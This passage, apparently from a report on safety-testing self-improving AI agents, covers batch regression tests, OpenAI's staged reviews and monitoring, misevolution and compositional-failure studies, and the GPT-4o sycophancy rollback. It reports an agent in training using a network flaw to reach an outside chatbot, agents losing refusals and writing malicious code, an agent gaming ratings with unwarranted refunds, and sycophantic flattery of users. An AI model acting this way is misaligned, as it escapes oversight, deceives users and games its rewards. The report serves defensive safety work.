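At the pace of Karpathy's two-day run, which kept 20 changes, a batch of 50 takes five days. A regression would be in place for an average of about two and a half days before the test begins. If each accepted change were released immediately to a service with a million runs a day, a doubled harm rate would cause about 250 extra harmful runs in that time. If the developer releases only versions that have passed the batch test, users aren't exposed to untested changes, but they wait up to five days longer for each improvement.

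As with other safety tests, the batch should pass only if the data rule out a doubling of the harm rate. With 185,000 runs of each version, a batch that leaves the rate unchanged passes about 85% of the time, and one that doubles it passes 5% of the time. If one accepted change in 200 contains such a regression, as in the earlier illustration, 22% of batches would contain at least one. About a third of batches would then fail, and more than a third of those failures would be false alarms.

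After a failure, the developer should first return to the last version that passed. This discards few real improvements, because about 44 of the 50 changes that passed the 5% capability test in the earlier example were no better than what they replaced. The developer can then search for the cause in a sandbox, starting with the version that existed after 25 of the 50 changes. The result shows whether to search the earlier or later half next, and repeating this halving narrows the search to a single change in at most six tests.

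With 185,000 runs per test, each step would give the right answer about 90% of the time, so all six would be right only about half the time. Doubling the runs for every version raises the chance that all six are right to about 84%, if the errors are independent. The search then takes about 2.2 million runs. Even if a third of batches need a search, the whole plan takes about a tenth of the runs needed to test every change. Before blaming the change that the search identifies, the developer should remove it from the failed version and test the result.

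Batch testing can also detect harm that is impractical to detect by testing changes one at a time. Suppose each of the 50 changes raises the harm rate by 2% of its original value. Together they double it, which the batch test would detect 95% of the time. Detecting any one of those increases would take more than 300 million runs per version. Because each change contributes equally to the harm, the developer has to undo many of them.

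Rollback restores only what the developer has saved. It can't recover files an agent has deleted or recall messages the agent has sent. If the loop has trained later models on the faulty version's output, those models need testing too.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's development into research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

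The reviews require more evidence as the model gains access to more people and systems. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the tests. Before employees can use a model outside the sandbox, OpenAI checks how well it follows its developers' intentions and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. Some tests target specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay logs of employees' work with Codex, the company's programming agent, to see how the new model tends to behave. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and re-examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

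Replayed work is useful partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem in relation to its fixed evaluations.

These reviews resemble batch tests because many changes share one expensive examination. But a move to a wider group of users triggers the review, so any number of changes can accumulate within a stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add a check within the research stage. A loop that edits its own harness might not need such a run, so it would still be useful to trigger a review after a set number of accepted changes as well.

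Staged use can also supply the many runs needed to detect rare harms. If employees ran 10,000 agent tasks a day, they would complete 30,000 in three days. If monitors caught every harmful run, three days without an alert would rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 for that kind of work. If monitors caught only half, it would rule out only rates above 2 in 10,000. Public users may also make requests that employees never make.

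Monitoring reduces exposure only if someone acts on the alert. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and the work pauses automatically if an internet connection is detected.

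### Improvement loops that made agents less safe

The earlier worked examples assumed that some changes would harm safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how often this happens in agents that improve themselves, and called the result *misevolution*. Their agents changed by retraining the model, storing memories, creating tools or reorganising the steps of their work.

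A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software repair tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned, with no change to the model's weights. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its instructions. The strategies reduced the share of requests it refused from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

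Another experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. AFlow ran for 20 rounds on programming problems, and the researchers kept the workflow with the best score. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow only generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers, so it might select working malicious code over a simple simulation of it.

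Even a small safety test would have caught both of these changes. If a candidate loses refusals on 45% of harmful requests and gains none, about 11 requests will produce five discordant pairs on average, all against the candidate. If discordant pairs were equally likely to go either way, all five would go against the candidate only 3% of the time. These loops selected for performance alone, so the results are weak evidence about a loop that already tests safety.

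Gradual harm is harder to catch with a gate that tests changes one at a time. Shao and colleagues followed models that wrote their own programming problems and trained on them, testing the models' safety every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. A gate would need the fixed reference described earlier to stop such a decline.

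The last experiment simulated a customer service agent that remembered earlier conversations and the ratings it had received. Its behaviour stayed stable for most of the first 60 rounds and then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. The logs support this explanation, but the size of the change is uncertain because each check used only ten test requests.

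No proposer submitted that refund as a candidate. The agent changed during ordinary use, so a gate that tests only proposed edits would have missed it. Testing a new version with an empty memory also can't show how it will behave after 60 rounds. A developer can freeze the memory after testing, or test the accumulated memories as a new change after a set number of conversations.

Telling the coding agent afterwards to treat its memories as references instead of rules only partly repaired the damage, raising its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% originally. Restoring the earlier memory would have been more reliable.

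Loops can also improve safety if they measure it. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between editing an agent's safety instructions and training its model. Each edit changes one component of the agent's harness, and a gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. The gate requires a minimum gain and rejects edits that reduce safety, usefulness or the quality of execution. With Qwen3.5-4B, the full method raised refusals on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks, from 29% to 84%. This gain came from both training and harness edits, so it does not measure the gate's effect. The gate also saves the information needed to undo each edit, which makes it much easier to find the edit that caused a later problem. But its acceptance rule has no stated error rate, and changing one component at a time does not ensure that the accepted components are safe together.

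### Changes that are harmful only together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem directly in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. In their introductory example, an agent may let an authorised group use a stored list of bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

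The experiments used updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools that existing self-improvement methods had generated. None of the updates was a deliberate attack. Each test ran the same request with the original harness, with each of two updates alone, and with both together. A pair counted only if the original harness was safe and each single update was both safe and useful. For groups of three updates, every smaller combination also had to pass.

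| Benchmark | Pairs unsafe together | Threes unsafe only together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary updates conflict. The AgentDojo cases come from 60 versions of one refund task and only 11 different updates, so many of the 22 failures may share a cause. In Agent Security Bench, the researchers chose tools that could take consequential actions. Still, the experiments show that two updates can pass separate safety tests and be unsafe together, even without an attacker.

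If the gate tests 50 candidates separately against the same incumbent and then merges all that pass, nobody has tested the merged version. If it tests each candidate on top of the changes already accepted, the second change in a dangerous pair runs together with the first, but the test detects the problem only if some task uses both. A safety test with no request from Bob would miss the bank account failure.

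Retesting the whole harness after each update left 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures undetected. Testing every combination in advance is impractical, because 50 changes form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Zhang and colleagues instead predict which groups of updates might interact, and check an action just before the agent takes it if every update in one of those groups is active. This left 2 failures undetected and checked 34% of actions, adding 33 seconds per task. Checking every action left 1 undetected but added 104 seconds per task. If a developer can't test every combination before acceptance, they may still be able to stop the harm during use.

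Combined failures also make it harder to find which change caused a batch to fail. Suppose changes 12 and 41 are dangerous only together. If the developer tests changes 1–25 and 26–50 separately on top of the reference, both halves will look safe. Testing the versions in the order the gate accepted them still works, because the first unsafe version is the one that added change 41. Removing change 41 fixes the problem, but change 12 contributed equally and could cause the same failure with a later edit.

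### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known failure of release testing, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes that had each looked good. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tested small training adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model for release. This update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a reward for answers that received a thumbs-up. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

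OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

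More data would not have prevented this mistake. People often like agreeable answers, so a larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in a result that partly reflected the model's sycophancy. The joint rule would also have accepted the update if none of its safety tests covered sycophancy. The strongest warning came from people who were not testing for anything specific.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when quantitative results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Human testers can't try every small automated edit, but they could play a similar role when changes are reviewed in batches. A tester's objection doesn't need to be statistically significant to justify delaying a release while the developer designs a proper test.

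### Certifying that nothing else changed

A developer can't test for a harm nobody has thought of, but can check whether an update changed behaviour it was not supposed to affect. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a way to certify this. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of request the update should affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can alter it later. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on unlabelled requests outside that scope. Every changed decision counts as *leakage*, even if the new one is better.

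An anytime-valid confidence sequence then gives an upper limit on the leakage rate. By the paper's formula, 158 requests with no changed decisions are enough to certify leakage below 5% with 95% confidence. Certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 149,000 such requests, compared with 30,000 for a test with a fixed sample size. Checking whether decisions changed doesn't require a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, so large samples are much cheaper.

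Usama and Qadir found that narrow training often changes decisions outside its intended scope. For updates meant to teach a subject or a policy, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope. A medical update to one Qwen model changed 9.9% of decisions outside medicine. Accuracy on those non-medical decisions overall rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem, even though 7.7% of decisions had switched between right and wrong.

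Also training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on unlabelled requests reduced leakage. Many updates could then be certified as having at most 5% leakage, using a few hundred to a few thousand requests. The drawback was usually small, though one of the two main models lost part of its small gain on medical questions.

Such a certificate could catch a maths update that changes which tool an agent uses for customer requests, even if nobody had listed that as a risk. It would also help with slow decline, because the limits for successive updates add up to a limit on total change outside all the declared scopes. But as with DISCERN, a limit on ordinary traffic is too loose for rare dangers, so dangerous requests need a separate comparison with its own limit.

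The method does not assess harm inside the declared scope, and many changes proposed in an automated loop have no natural limit to their scope. A new learning rate may affect every answer, so an accurate declaration would cover all requests and leave none outside the scope to certify. The same applies to an update meant to change a chatbot's general personality, like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

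When Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model with its requests grouped differently, 11–21% of its open-ended chat responses changed in substance. The method certified no updates on that kind of output. For now, it suits decisions that a program can compare exactly, such as multiple-choice answers or classifications.
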